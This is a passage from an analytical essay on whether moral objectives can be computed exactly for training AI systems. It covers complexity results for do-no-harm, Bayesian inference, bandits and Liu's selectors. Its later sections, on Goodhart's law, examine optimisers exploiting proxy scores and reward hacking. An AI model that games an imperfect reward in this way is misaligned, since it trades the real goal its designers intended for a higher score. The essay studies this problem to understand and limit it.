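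### Why harm is hard to check

Do-no-harm requires testing whether the harm would have happened if the agent had not done what it did. This counterfactual test is difficult because a plan contains many actions, and a checker has to decide which to remove.

Removing one action at a time is not enough. A care robot might give a patient two doses of a drug, either of which alone would make her ill. She would still have been ill if the robot had skipped only one dose, and well only if it had skipped both.

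Checking what would have happened without the whole plan can also miss a harm. Suppose the heating in the patient's room is off, and the robot turns it on and then off again. She would have been just as cold without the plan, but warm if the robot had skipped the second action. Lindner and colleagues count a plan as harmful if it removes a harm and then brings it back.

Skipping one action can change the effects of later ones, so the obvious method is to remove every non-empty subset of the actions in turn and recompute the outcome each time. A plan with 20 actions has 1,048,575 such subsets. If removing one of them avoids the harm, naming that subset is a short proof that the plan is impermissible, which is why deciding permissibility is in co-NP. To show that a plan is permissible, a checker has to rule out every subset.

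There might have been a faster method, but Lindner and colleagues prove that none runs in polynomial time unless P equals NP. They turn a logical formula into a plan. For each variable in the formula, the plan has an action that makes the variable true, and skipping the action leaves it false. Later actions check the parts of the formula, and one of them removes a harm if every part is true. The last action puts the harm back. So the agent could have avoided the harm, by skipping the last action and the right selection of earlier ones, exactly if some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula. (The printed proof gives the action that removes the harm the opposite effect, which must be a slip.)

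Double effect is hard to check for the same reason, since one of its five conditions requires testing whether a harm was a means to the goal. Checking the other four takes polynomial time.

Testing for harm by removing one action at a time takes less computation, but designers who trained a system on that test would be using a proxy with an obvious weakness. A robot that gives the patient one harmful dose would fail the test, but a robot that gives her two would pass, because removing either dose still leaves the other to harm her.

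### Goodness can be cheap when rightness is not

The result for utilitarianism is less of a problem for training than it seems, because it concerns *rightness*, which depends on a comparison with every reachable state. The *goodness* of the final state is a sum with one term for each variable (four in the trolley problem). A training algorithm can run a plan, add up the utilities and adjust the system. A plan that reaches a state worth 4 scores 4, even if another plan would have reached a state worth 6.

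Designers can use goodness as the score, because the plans with the highest goodness are exactly the right ones. A plan is right, on this definition, if its final state is as good as any the agent could have reached. Goodness also ranks the wrong plans, which helps an algorithm that improves a system in small steps.

A system trained this way will often miss the best plan because finding it is still hard, but its regret will come from incomplete search, not a wrong score. If the best reachable state is worth 100 and the system reaches 70, further training may bring it to 80, and any increase in the score is a real improvement. With a proxy, further training may raise the score while the true value falls. Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible is therefore not enough to establish line 3 of the argument, that designers have to train on an approximation. Insofar as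 the conclusion rests on the difficulty of optimisation, it shows that machines will fall short of the best act, which can happen even with an exact score.

The same split appears in a model without utilities. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent with a ranked list of values, such as not harming humans and not leaving doors open. The agent compares plans by the values they satisfy, starting with the most important. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker) reports that comparing two plans takes polynomial time, while testing whether any better plan exists is PSPACE-complete.

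Do-no-harm has no easily computed substitute of this kind. The total severity of the harms in the final state is easy to compute, but it includes harms that the agent did not cause. A robot trained to minimise that total would pull the lever, because one death is less bad than five, even though do-no-harm forbids it.

### Hard problems with easy cases

These theorems all concern the worst case in a class of problems. An exponential-time method is practical if the input is always small, as with Stenseke's four acts. Some NP-hard problems are hard only when one part of the input is large, and the running time grows slowly with the rest. Programs can also handle many ordinary cases of a problem that has been proved hard. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018) describes and evaluates several approaches to generating plans that satisfy do-no-harm.

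An agent may also be able to reuse the results of a long calculation. Stenseke and Balkenius simulated agents that repeatedly faced the same ten situations. One agent tried every act in a situation, then reviewed all the results each time the situation came up. Another stored the best act as a rule. Both ended up choosing the best acts, but the agent with rules used a twentieth of the computation. This reduction depends on meeting the same situations again, but a language model in training constantly produces new outputs, and designers need a score for each one.

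### The halting problem

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) makes the stronger claim that undecidability rules out moral machines. Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, and the paper infers from this that an artificial agent cannot know in advance whether its deliberation will ever reach an answer. It applies this argument to a military drone that encounters human shields, though it concedes that some of the drone's decisions are computable.

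This concession weakens the argument considerably. Turing's theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether any given program halts, but the answer for a particular program may be obvious. A program that asks an oracle about each of n acts and then picks the best will stop after n questions. Designers can also give an agent a time limit and a default act, so it always stops. As far as anyone knows, people cannot solve the halting problem either, so an argument of this form would seem to rule out moral people too.

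Some questions about what a program will do remain undecidable even when its running time is limited. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) considers programs that always stop within a number of steps proportional to the length of their input. It proves that no algorithm can tell, for every such program, whether some input would make it carry out a given instruction, such as firing a weapon. Such a program could take an input of length n, simulate another program for n steps, and fire if the simulated program has stopped by then. Some input makes it fire if and only if the simulated program eventually stops, so an algorithm that could always tell whether such an input exists could solve the halting problem.

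Rice's theorem extends the halting result to every non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs do, as *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) explains.

These theorems limit what designers can prove about a machine's behaviour on every possible input. But training scores one output at a time, and designers can find out what a program with a time limit does on a given input by running it. Undecidability affects the score only if the objective refers to a computation or a future without limit, as "This system never injures anyone" does. Observers will eventually find out if the system injures someone, but they can never confirm by watching it that it will not.

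### What makes a single score expensive

Line 3 of the argument needs a difficulty that affects evaluation, and three of the difficulties above do so.

One is a long horizon, though even an infinite future can be easy to evaluate if the world is simple. Imagine a patient who is either well, which is worth 1 a day, or ill, which is worth 0. If she is well, she stays well the next day with probability 0.9, and if she is ill, she recovers with probability 0.5. Each day's delay multiplies value by 0.9. Let W be the total value of all her days if she starts well, and I the total if she starts ill. Then

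W = 1 + 0.9(0.9W + 0.1I)

I = 0.9(0.5W + 0.5I)

The solution is W ≈ 8.59 and I ≈ 7.03, so curing her today is worth about 1.56. The sum has infinitely many terms, but two equations give its exact value. But this method needs one equation for every state of the world, and a world with only 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states. With thousands of features, designers cannot list the states. Unless the features split into small independent groups, designers have to cut off the sum or treat different states as the same, and either step makes the score approximate.

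A score is also hard to compute when it depends on effects the agent cannot observe, because an expected value has to cover every possibility consistent with the evidence. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, by Grandi and colleagues, gives the example of a childcare robot that moves toys between itself and two children, who can move toys too. If the robot knows what the children will do, each of its plans has one outcome, and comparing two plans is easy. If it doesn't know, it can compare the plans by their best or worst outcomes, but it has to allow for everything the children might do. Each child has 25 options at each step, so they could act in 390,625 different ways during a two-step plan. Comparing two plans this way is PSPACE-complete in general.

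Designers could keep the calculation fast by using only simple Bayesian networks, such as chains. The score would then be exact for that network. But Stenseke points out that a simple network may misrepresent the real causal relationships, in which case the error is in the model rather than the calculation.

The remaining difficulty is counterfactual comparison, which designers face only under some moral theories. Utilitarians can avoid it, because subtracting the value of doing nothing from every option leaves the ranking unchanged, so a training score can omit that baseline. People who think that causing harm is worse than allowing it need to know what the agent caused. So do people who care about blame, and Grandi and colleagues prove that judging whether an agent would be to blame for violating a value is also PSPACE-complete.

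QACI defines value in terms of what a person would have answered to a different question, even if the resulting values are purely utilitarian. Designers would have to compute that counterfactual answer before they could score any output exactly.

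## Whether approximation escapes the difficulty

Designers who cannot compute an exact score may still be able to compute one that is nearly right. Some problems that are hard to solve exactly have fast, accurate approximations. For others, computer scientists have proved that no fast approximation has a useful guarantee of accuracy, assuming certain widely believed conjectures hold. Bayesian networks involve problems of both kinds.

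### Estimating a probability by simulation

Suppose a council is deciding whether to open a dam, and a Bayesian network describes how rainfall, river levels and the dam affect the chance of a flood. Computing that chance exactly may be intractable, but the council can simulate the network. Each run draws values for the variables that depend on nothing else, then for the variables that depend on those, and so on until it determines whether a flood occurs. The share of runs that end in a flood estimates the chance of one. About 18,500 runs put the estimate within 0.01 of the true value at least 95 per cent of the time, whether the network has ten variables or ten thousand.

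This works well if an *absolute error* of 0.01 is acceptable, but in some moral decisions it isn't. An act with a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people causes 8,000 deaths in expectation. In 18,500 runs, the simulation will probably produce no such disaster and put its probability at zero, which is well within 0.01 of the truth. Yet an error of 0.01 in this probability could amount to 80 million expected deaths.

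The decision-maker here needs a small *relative error*, such as an estimate within 10 per cent of the true probability. According to Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee this for every network unless P equals NP. Such an algorithm would return zero only when the probability is zero, so it could be used to determine whether a formula encoded in the network has a solution.

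### Taking evidence into account

Most decisions depend on what the agent has observed. To estimate the probability of a flood given that a siren is sounding, the council can discard every run in which the siren is silent. If the siren sounds in one run in a million, the council needs 18.5 billion runs to keep 18,500.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed absolute error below 1/2 for every network once an agent takes even one observation into account. An algorithm that always returns 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, so guaranteeing anything better than this blind guess is intractable.

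The network of 60 fair coins that encodes a logical formula shows why. Suppose a fast algorithm could estimate probabilities with an error below 1/2, and we used it to estimate the probability that the first coin is heads, given that the formula is true. The estimate would be above 1/2 if every solution has heads, since the true probability is then 1, and below 1/2 if every solution has tails, since it is then 0. So fixing the coin on the side the estimate favours always leaves at least one solution, if there was one to begin with. Doing the same for each coin in turn would find a solution, if one exists, among more than a billion billion combinations with only 60 estimates, and the result is easy to check.

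Randomised algorithms don't avoid this. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that no fast randomised algorithm can give a good estimate with high probability for every network unless RP contains NP. RP is the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve while making mistakes only when the right answer is "yes". Most complexity theorists think RP equals P, so they don't expect it to contain all of NP.

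These results matter in cognitive science, where many researchers model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner. When critics object that the calculations are intractable, these researchers often reply that the brain approximates them. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij answer in a 2011 letter, *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, that approximation alone does not make a problem tractable. Their example is finding the most probable explanation of some observations, such as the combination of diseases that best accounts for a patient's symptoms. Finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest is also NP-hard, as is finding one with a probability of at least q, for any q between 0 and 1.

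They accept that approximate algorithms often run fast and perform well. But they argue that this happens on a restricted set of inputs, and that the restriction, not the approximation, makes the problem tractable. Someone who defends an approximate moral score would then have to say which situations it covers.

### Restless bandits

A nurse who can visit one patient a day faces a *restless bandit*, a planning problem in which an agent works on one of several projects while the others keep changing. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994) proved in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control* that finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard even when nothing is random.

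Guha, Munagala and Shi (2007) point out in *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* that the same proof rules out approximation. The proof shows that even deciding whether the best policy earns any reward is PSPACE-hard. An algorithm that estimated the best reward to within a factor of two, or of a thousand, would return zero exactly when the best reward is zero, so it would settle that question. No such algorithm runs in polynomial time unless P equals PSPACE, which would also make P equal to NP.

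Some restless bandits are much easier. For example, a drone might patrol many sites, each of which switches at random between having something to report and having nothing, whatever the drone does. The drone learns a site's condition only by going there. For problems of this kind, Guha and colleagues give a fast method that earns at least roughly half the best possible long-run reward. *LP-based policies for restless bandits* studies another favourable case, in which the agent has many independent projects and can work on a fixed share of them at each step. Under certain conditions, policies that are feasible to compute approach the best possible reward as the number of projects grows.

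A method can also work well in practice without a good guarantee. The Whittle index, a popular rule for restless bandits, gives each project a number and picks the project with the highest number. Guha and colleagues report that it performs excellently in practice, but they also describe a machine maintenance problem in which the best possible reward exceeds the rule's reward by a factor that grows with the number of machines.

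The restless bandit theorem is less of an obstacle to training than Dagum and Luby's. Finding a good policy is hard, but designers can still score any given policy by simulating it.

### Liu's threshold

In the economics working paper *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) finds that a threshold like Dagum and Luby's blind guess also applies to choosing an act.

In Liu's model, an agent chooses among a few actions whose payoffs depend on an unknown state of the world. The payoffs and the prior probabilities of the states are fixed, and only the evidence varies. A *sampler* is a program that takes the state and some random bits and outputs a signal. The agent sees the signal and the sampler's code, but has no table of how likely each signal is in each state. A drug regulator is in this position if it knows how a trial recruits patients and how the laboratory tests them,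 but not how often a dangerous drug would pass. A *selector* is an algorithm that takes the code and the signal and returns an action. Liu calls a selector tractable if it runs in time polynomial in the combined length of the code and the signal.

Suppose there are two equally likely states and three actions:

| Action | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Lowest share of the best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
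| A | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| B | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| C | 6 | 6 | 60% |

If p is the probability of state 1 after the signal, A is worth 1 + 9p, B is worth 10 − 9p and C is worth 6. So A is best when p is above 5/9, B is best when p is below 4/9, and C is best in between.

Liu's first theorem concerns selectors that always return the best action. If P differs from PP, a tractable selector of this kind exists only when a single action is best in every state, so that the agent can ignore the signal. PP includes the problem of deciding whether more than half of all possible assignments satisfy a formula. PP also contains NP, so assuming that P differs from PP is safer than assuming that P differs from NP. In the proof, the sampler puts p slightly above a boundary such as 5/9 if most assignments satisfy the formula, and slightly below it otherwise. Mistakes this close to a boundary cause almost no regret,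 because A and C are then worth nearly the same. The theorem therefore matters little to designers who would accept a small regret.

The second theorem is more worrying, because it allows for large errors. An agent who always chooses C gets at least 60 per cent of the best expected payoff after every signal. Liu proves that no fast deterministic selector can guarantee more than 60 per cent after every signal, for every sampler, unless P equals NP. In general, the threshold is

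γ = maxₐ minₛ u(a, s)/M(s)

where u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in state s, and M(s) is the best payoff available in that state. Any constant action that attains the maximum achieves this share without looking at the signal, and improving on it even slightly is intractable.

The proof resembles the search with coins. Suppose a fast selector guaranteed 61 per cent. We make two copies of a formula, setting its first variable to true in the first copy and false in the second. The sampler picks a random assignment for the remaining variables. In state 1, it outputs "red" if the assignment satisfies the first copy, and in state 2, if it satisfies the second. Otherwise it outputs "green".

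If only the first copy has a solution, a red signal proves that the state is 1, and the selector has to return A, because B and C score only 1 and 6 out of a possible 10. So if the selector returns B or C after red, the first copy can't be the only one with a solution, and a search for a solution can drop it. If the selector returns A, the search can drop the second copy for the same reason. Repeating this for each variable leaves a single assignment to check. So the selector would make an NP-complete problem easy, even with only two states and two signals.

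The figure of 60 per cent depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 90 to every payoff changes no decision but raises C's guarantee to 96 per cent. This matters for moral value, because philosophers disagree about where its zero lies. Regret doesn't depend on the zero. By the same reasoning as before, C's expected regret is never more than 4, and no fast deterministic selector can guarantee less than 4 after every signal unless P equals NP.

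Tossing a coin between A and B doesn't help, since it yields 5.5 on average in either state. If C yielded only 5, the coin toss would raise the guarantee from 50 to 55 per cent. Liu shows that exceeding the best guarantee of this kind is again intractable unless NP equals RP.

### When sampling works

Liu then requires a selector to do well only on average over signals, rather than after every signal. An agent who always knew the state would average 10 in the example, and one who ignored the signal would average 6, so the threshold is again 60 per cent. No fast selector can beat that threshold for every sampler unless BPP equals SZK. BPP contains the problems that fast randomised algorithms solve with a small chance of error. SZK includes the problem of telling whether two programs produce nearly identical or almost completely different random outputs, and some cryptography depends on this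 being hard. Assuming that BPP and SZK differ is stronger than assuming that P and NP differ, so this theorem has a less secure basis. Letting the selector randomise and fail some fixed fraction of the time does not change the threshold.

The hard cases in this proof have exponentially many possible signals. When there are only a few signals, a simple method works. The agent runs the sampler many times in each state, records how often each signal appears, and treats these frequencies as the true likelihoods. With 100 possible signals in the example, Liu's formula requires about 128,000 runs per state to achieve 95 per cent of the best average payoff with 99 per cent confidence. If the signal could be any string of 60 bits, the formula would require more than a billion trillion runs.

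This guarantee allows rare failures. The recorded frequencies have a 1 per cent chance of being too unrepresentative to use. Even if they are representative enough, the agent may choose badly after a signal that never came up in the runs, because such a signal barely affects the average. The method also needs more runs when the stakes are high, because the number of runs grows with the square of the largest payoff. If one outcome mattered a thousand times more and the payoff from ignoring the signal stayed the same, the agent would need a million times as many runs.

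Liu's theorems limit how well a fast agent can choose, but scoring its choices is easy in this model. Designers can draw a state at random, run the sampler, give the signal to the system and record the payoff of the action it returns. Liu's proofs use this method to estimate a selector's average payoff. The score for each choice is noisy but correct on average, so a system trained on it isn't optimising a proxy for its payoff in the simulation.

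In real situations, designers do not know the true state, so they need an expected value given the evidence. That value depends on the kind of probability that Dagum and Luby proved hard to approximate. Training in simulation avoids calculating this probability, but the simulator must then represent the world correctly, including the long-run effects of acts.

### Problems with structure

A defender of approximation can reply that real problems have structure that the hard cases lack. One useful kind is low *treewidth*, meaning that a network's connections nearly form a tree. The time for exact inference grows exponentially with treewidth, but only in proportion to the number of variables. A network of 1,000 yes-or-no variables needs roughly 64,000 table entries if its treewidth is 5, and over two billion billion if it is 50. Kwisthout and colleagues note that low treewidth also makes it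 tractable to find the most probable explanation.

Approximation is also easier when no probability is too extreme. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, attribute the hardness of approximation to networks that allow conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. In the network of 60 coins, the agent observes with certainty that the formula is true, which may be an extremely rare event. Suppose it instead hears an unreliable alarm that sounds with probability 0.9 if the formula is true and 0.1 if it is false. The alarm sounds in at least a tenth of all runs, and the agent can keep those runs.

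Dagum and Luby's algorithm uses this kind of *bounded variance* to guarantee a small relative error with high probability. According to Kwisthout, the condition has to hold only for the variables the agent observes or asks about, but the agent must not observe too many of them. If it hears 20 such alarms, the chance of all of them sounding could be as low as one in a hundred billion billion. A description of a moral situation may easily contain 20 relevant facts.

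Short horizons make planning easier. An agent with two acts and two possible observations at each step has 8 possible policies over two steps and 128 over three, few enough to evaluate one by one. But a consequentialist who cares about the distant future can't accept a horizon of three steps. Any of these structures may also misrepresent the world, as simple networks can.

### Worst cases and typical cases

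These hardness theorems also concern the worst case, so an algorithm that fails on one situation in a billion still counts as a failure. Liu acknowledges that the theorems do not imply that every sampler is hard to interpret.

Training often produces approximations that are good on average. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) describe a biologist who measures three insects of a new species, at 16, 12 and 15 cm. She knows that the mean lengths of species average 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Bayes' rule predicts about 13.8 cm for the next insect. A neural network can learn from many simulated species to make nearly the same predictions. Its training score depends only on how much probability it gave to the length that came next, so nobody has to compute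 the Bayesian answer during training.

Binz and colleagues know of no theorem guaranteeing that training will find the best predictor, though in practice it often comes close. The network is also scored on its average performance across the simulated species. A species with a mean length of 40 cm would almost never be simulated, so the network could predict its members' lengths very badly with almost no effect on its score.

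None of the hardness theorems is about morality, so applying them to moral evaluation is an inference. It assumes that evaluating a moral objective requires computing expected values given evidence, which is plausible for many forms of consequentialism. It also assumes that hard cases will come up. Moral situations rarely have the form of a logical formula, but some evidence is hard to interpret by design. Liu suggests that a sender might exploit this by making decision-relevant information difficult to extract.

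For a rich moral objective, an average-case guarantee is usually the most that designers can hope for, and they can get one by testing. If they check a score on 3,000 random cases and find no serious error, they can be 95 per cent confident that serious errors occur in fewer than about one in 1,000 such cases. But they need the correct value for every test case, so the cases have to be small, have a convenient structure or come from a simulator. The guarantee also covers only cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, and a system that optimises the score will change which cases come up.

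## When an error in an approximation can be exploited

Premise 4 of the argument is that strong optimisation finds and exploits an approximation's errors. This is sometimes false, because some errors are too small to do much damage and others are too hard to find.

### How much a bounded error can cost

Suppose a score is never more than e away from an option's true value. Let V be the true value, S the score, a the option with the highest score and b the option with the highest true value. Then

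V(a) ≥ S(a) − e ≥ S(b) − e ≥ V(b) − 2e

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because a has the highest score. So the regret from choosing a is at most 2e, however many options the optimiser searches. If every score is within 1 life year of the truth, even a perfect optimiser loses at most 2 life years. It can lose the full 2 if, for example, the best option is worth 10 and scores 9, while the option it picks is worth 8 and also scores 9.

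An optimiser therefore cannot turn every error into a large loss, so the claim that every approximation is gameable is false in that sense. A system may still choose a slightly worse option because it scores slightly better, but premise 4 is only worrying if some options have large errors.

Even large errors can be harmless. The error of an option is S − V. Since the chosen option a scores at least as high as the best option b, the regret is at most the error of a minus the error of b. A score that is 1,000 too high for every option still ranks them all correctly. Underrating bad options is also harmless. An optimiser loses a lot only if the score overrates a bad option relative to the best one.

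The 2e bound needs a worst-case guarantee. For a rich moral objective, designers will usually have only an average-case one.

### Why a small average error does not help

Suppose a system chooses among a million plans. Ten of them are disasters worth −100, and the rest have values spread evenly from 0 to 100. The system's approximate score is correct for every plan except the disasters, which it puts at 101. The mean error is 10 × 201 / 1,000,000, or about 0.002. But if the system searches every plan for the highest score, it picks a disaster, and its regret is 200.

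Designers would probably miss the problem in testing. If they check 3,000 random plans, they have a 97 per cent chance of finding no error.

A weaker optimiser might draw plans at random and carry out the one with the highest score. More draws help it at first, then hurt it:

| Random draws | Chance of choosing a disaster | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 90.9 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 98.8 |
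| 1,000 | 1% | 97.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 81.0 |
| 100,000 | 63% | −26.4 |
| Every plan searched | 100% | −100 |

The expected value peaks at about 99.1, with roughly 220 draws. After that, more draws improve the best of the good plans only slightly, but each one adds the same small risk of a disaster. The score of the chosen plan keeps rising, so designers who watched only the score would miss the decline in expected value.

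The mean error is only 0.002 because each disaster has a weight of one in a million in the average. The optimiser gives the disasters much more weight because they have the ten highest scores.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People usually state *Goodhart's law* more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

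*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest kind. Choosing the option with the highest score also selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. Suppose the true values and the errors are independent and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Then an option that scores 40 is worth 20 on average and one that scores 30 is worth 15, so the option with the higher score is still the better choice.

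In *extremal* Goodhart, the score tracks the true value over the ordinary range of options but fails at the extremes. A system might learn from patients on small doses that more of a drug improves health, and then recommend a fatal dose. This can happen because the designers had too little data or chose too simple a formula, or because the relationship between the score and the true value changes, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can measure.

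*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an action raises the score without affecting the thing it measures. For example, a teacher can raise her students' grades by altering them, but the students learn nothing from this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a less obvious case, in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are long. If a reward model learns to favour length, training against it will produce longer answers that are no more informative.

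*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

When a score is inexact, only the regressional kind is inevitable. A designer who has an exact function can in principle avoid the others by calculating the true values of extreme options and adding them to the training data, but only for options whose values the designer can feasibly calculate.

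### Leaving something out

Approximations often ignore part of what matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this problem when resources are limited. In its example, a system recommends content to users, and true utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, because users have limited attention. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

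Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a true utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the attributes it is rewarded for, true utility rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are 0. True utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

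Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed score of this kind eventually pushes true utility below any given level, whichever attributes the designers leave out. The theorem requires that utility increase with every attribute and that the attributes compete for resources. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low, and the system must raise the score as high as possible. If the omitted attributes cannot fall far, the loss is limited, as in the example.

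The theorem is relevant to approximations that cut off a sum of future welfare, because they omit everything after the cut-off. With a discount factor of 0.9, consider an act that adds 10 units of welfare at the first step and removes 10 at every step from the fifth onwards. An approximation that counts four steps scores it at 10, but its true value is about −56. A system that optimises this score has an incentive to postpone harm past the fourth step whenever doing so brings any benefit earlier. Approximations that treat everyone in a group alike have a similar weakness, because they ignore how welfare is distributed within the group.

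### Giving things the wrong weight

A score can include everything that matters and still weight it wrongly. For example, a robot might spend up to ten hours in total on two tasks. An hour on the first task is worth 2 units and an hour on the second is worth 1, but the score swaps these values.

A learning algorithm that always follows the steepest increase in the score starts by adding two hours of the second task for every hour of the first. True value rises too, because both tasks are worth something. When the ten hours run out, the robot is spending 3⅓ hours on the first task and 6⅔ on the second, with a true value of about 13.3. From then on, the algorithm can raise the score only by moving hours from the first task to the second, and the true value falls to 10.

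Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same thing happens in any problem with finitely many states and actions. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies make each policy a point in a many-dimensional shape with flat faces. The score and the true value each correspond to a direction in that space. An optimiser that starts inside the shape first moves in the score's direction, and the true value rises as long as the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and each turn may take it in a direction that lowers the true value.

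The smaller the angle, the less likely this is, and at an angle of zero the two rank every policy identically. Karwowski and colleagues also ran simulations in small grid worlds and other artificial environments, with randomly generated rewards. In 19.3 per cent of these experiments, the true reward was lower at the end than it had been earlier in the optimisation. That figure is a poor guide to how often a moral score would fail, because it depends on how the rewards were generated. But the experiments show that optimising a wrong score can be harmless even when nothing restrains the optimiser.

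### Scores that never reverse a comparison

Designers might hope for a proxy that is incomplete but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. A proxy is *unhackable* if it and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders. It may score a better policy and a worse one equally, but it never scores the worse one higher.

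Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 unit. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, because any set of rooms that scores higher than another is worth at least as much. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms.

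The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. It then ranks cleaning the attic with probability 0.1, and otherwise doing nothing, above cleaning the kitchen for certain. The proxy scores these policies at 0.1 and 0, but they are worth 0.1 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may use any policy, including ones that randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. The result still holds if the policies are limited to those that come close to the best possible reward, or to those that hardly randomise. With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy does exist, except in some degenerate cases that a later paper, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), had to exclude. The theorems cover problems with finitely many states and actions, where the reward at each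 step depends only on the current state and action.

The theorem is compatible with the 2e bound. An inexact score reverses some comparison, but the bound limits the loss from any reversal. In the cleaning example, the two policies whose order is reversed are both far from the best. A robot that maximises the proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom, and at worst it neglects the kitchen, losing 1 unit out of 3.

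Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Some reversals involve behaviour with a high true value and a low score, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. Their example is that a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change in the process. They also conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so cannot be optimised safely. The theorem supports the claim that these rewards are hackable, but whether optimising them is unsafe also depends on how large the reversals are and whether the optimiser reaches them.

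### When the predictions are wrong

Someone who approximates an expected value may have the right values but the wrong predictions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility theorem to this case. Suppose an agent plans with an inaccurate model of how the world changes. If the agent may use any policy, the model ranks at least two policies in the wrong order, unless it happens to produce the same ranking as reality or treats all policies as equal. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies no longer guarantees that a useful safe model exists.

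The paper also works out how large the reversals can be. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any event at the next step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent's *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. No reversal exceeds ε, in the sense that the model and reality disagree by more than ε each, as long as the effective horizon is at most

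H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the horizon H is 11. To reach a horizon of 101 with the same tolerance, the model must be a hundred times more accurate, with δ = 0.0001.

Small prediction errors therefore matter a great deal to an agent that cares about the distant future. If δ stays at 0.01 and the horizon grows to 1,001, the formula allows reversals of about 910, although no policy can earn more than 1,001. The 2e bound still applies, but e may be nearly as large as everything at stake. The formula describes the worst case, and many inaccurate models will do much better, but the paper proves that the bound is tight, so designers who know only δ cannot get a better guarantee. A consequentialist who gives equal weight to people whenever they live has no finite horizon, so the theorem gives them no guarantee.

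### Errors with heavy tails

If errors have no upper limit, the result of strong optimisation depends on their distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as the true value plus an error. They ask how the average true value changes when an optimiser accepts only options that score above a threshold, and that threshold rises.

Whether an error in an approximation can be exploited depends on how rare extreme errors are. A distribution is *light-tailed*, like that of heights, if the probability of a value above x shrinks at least exponentially fast as x grows. It is *heavy-tailed*, like that of financial returns, if this probability shrinks more slowly.

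Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error has the same distribution, an option that scores 10 is worth 5 on average, and one that scores 100 is worth 50. Now suppose the error is heavy-tailed, with a probability density that falls off like 1/x⁴. An error of 10 is far more likely than a true value of 5, so an option that scores 10 is worth only about 0.4 on average, and one that scores 100 is worth about 0.04. As the optimiser finds options with higher scores, their average true value falls towards 0, which is what it would get by picking at random.

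In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also find that the tail of the discrepancy's distribution determines the outcome. They distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which too much optimisation is useless, from a *strong* one, under which it is harmful.

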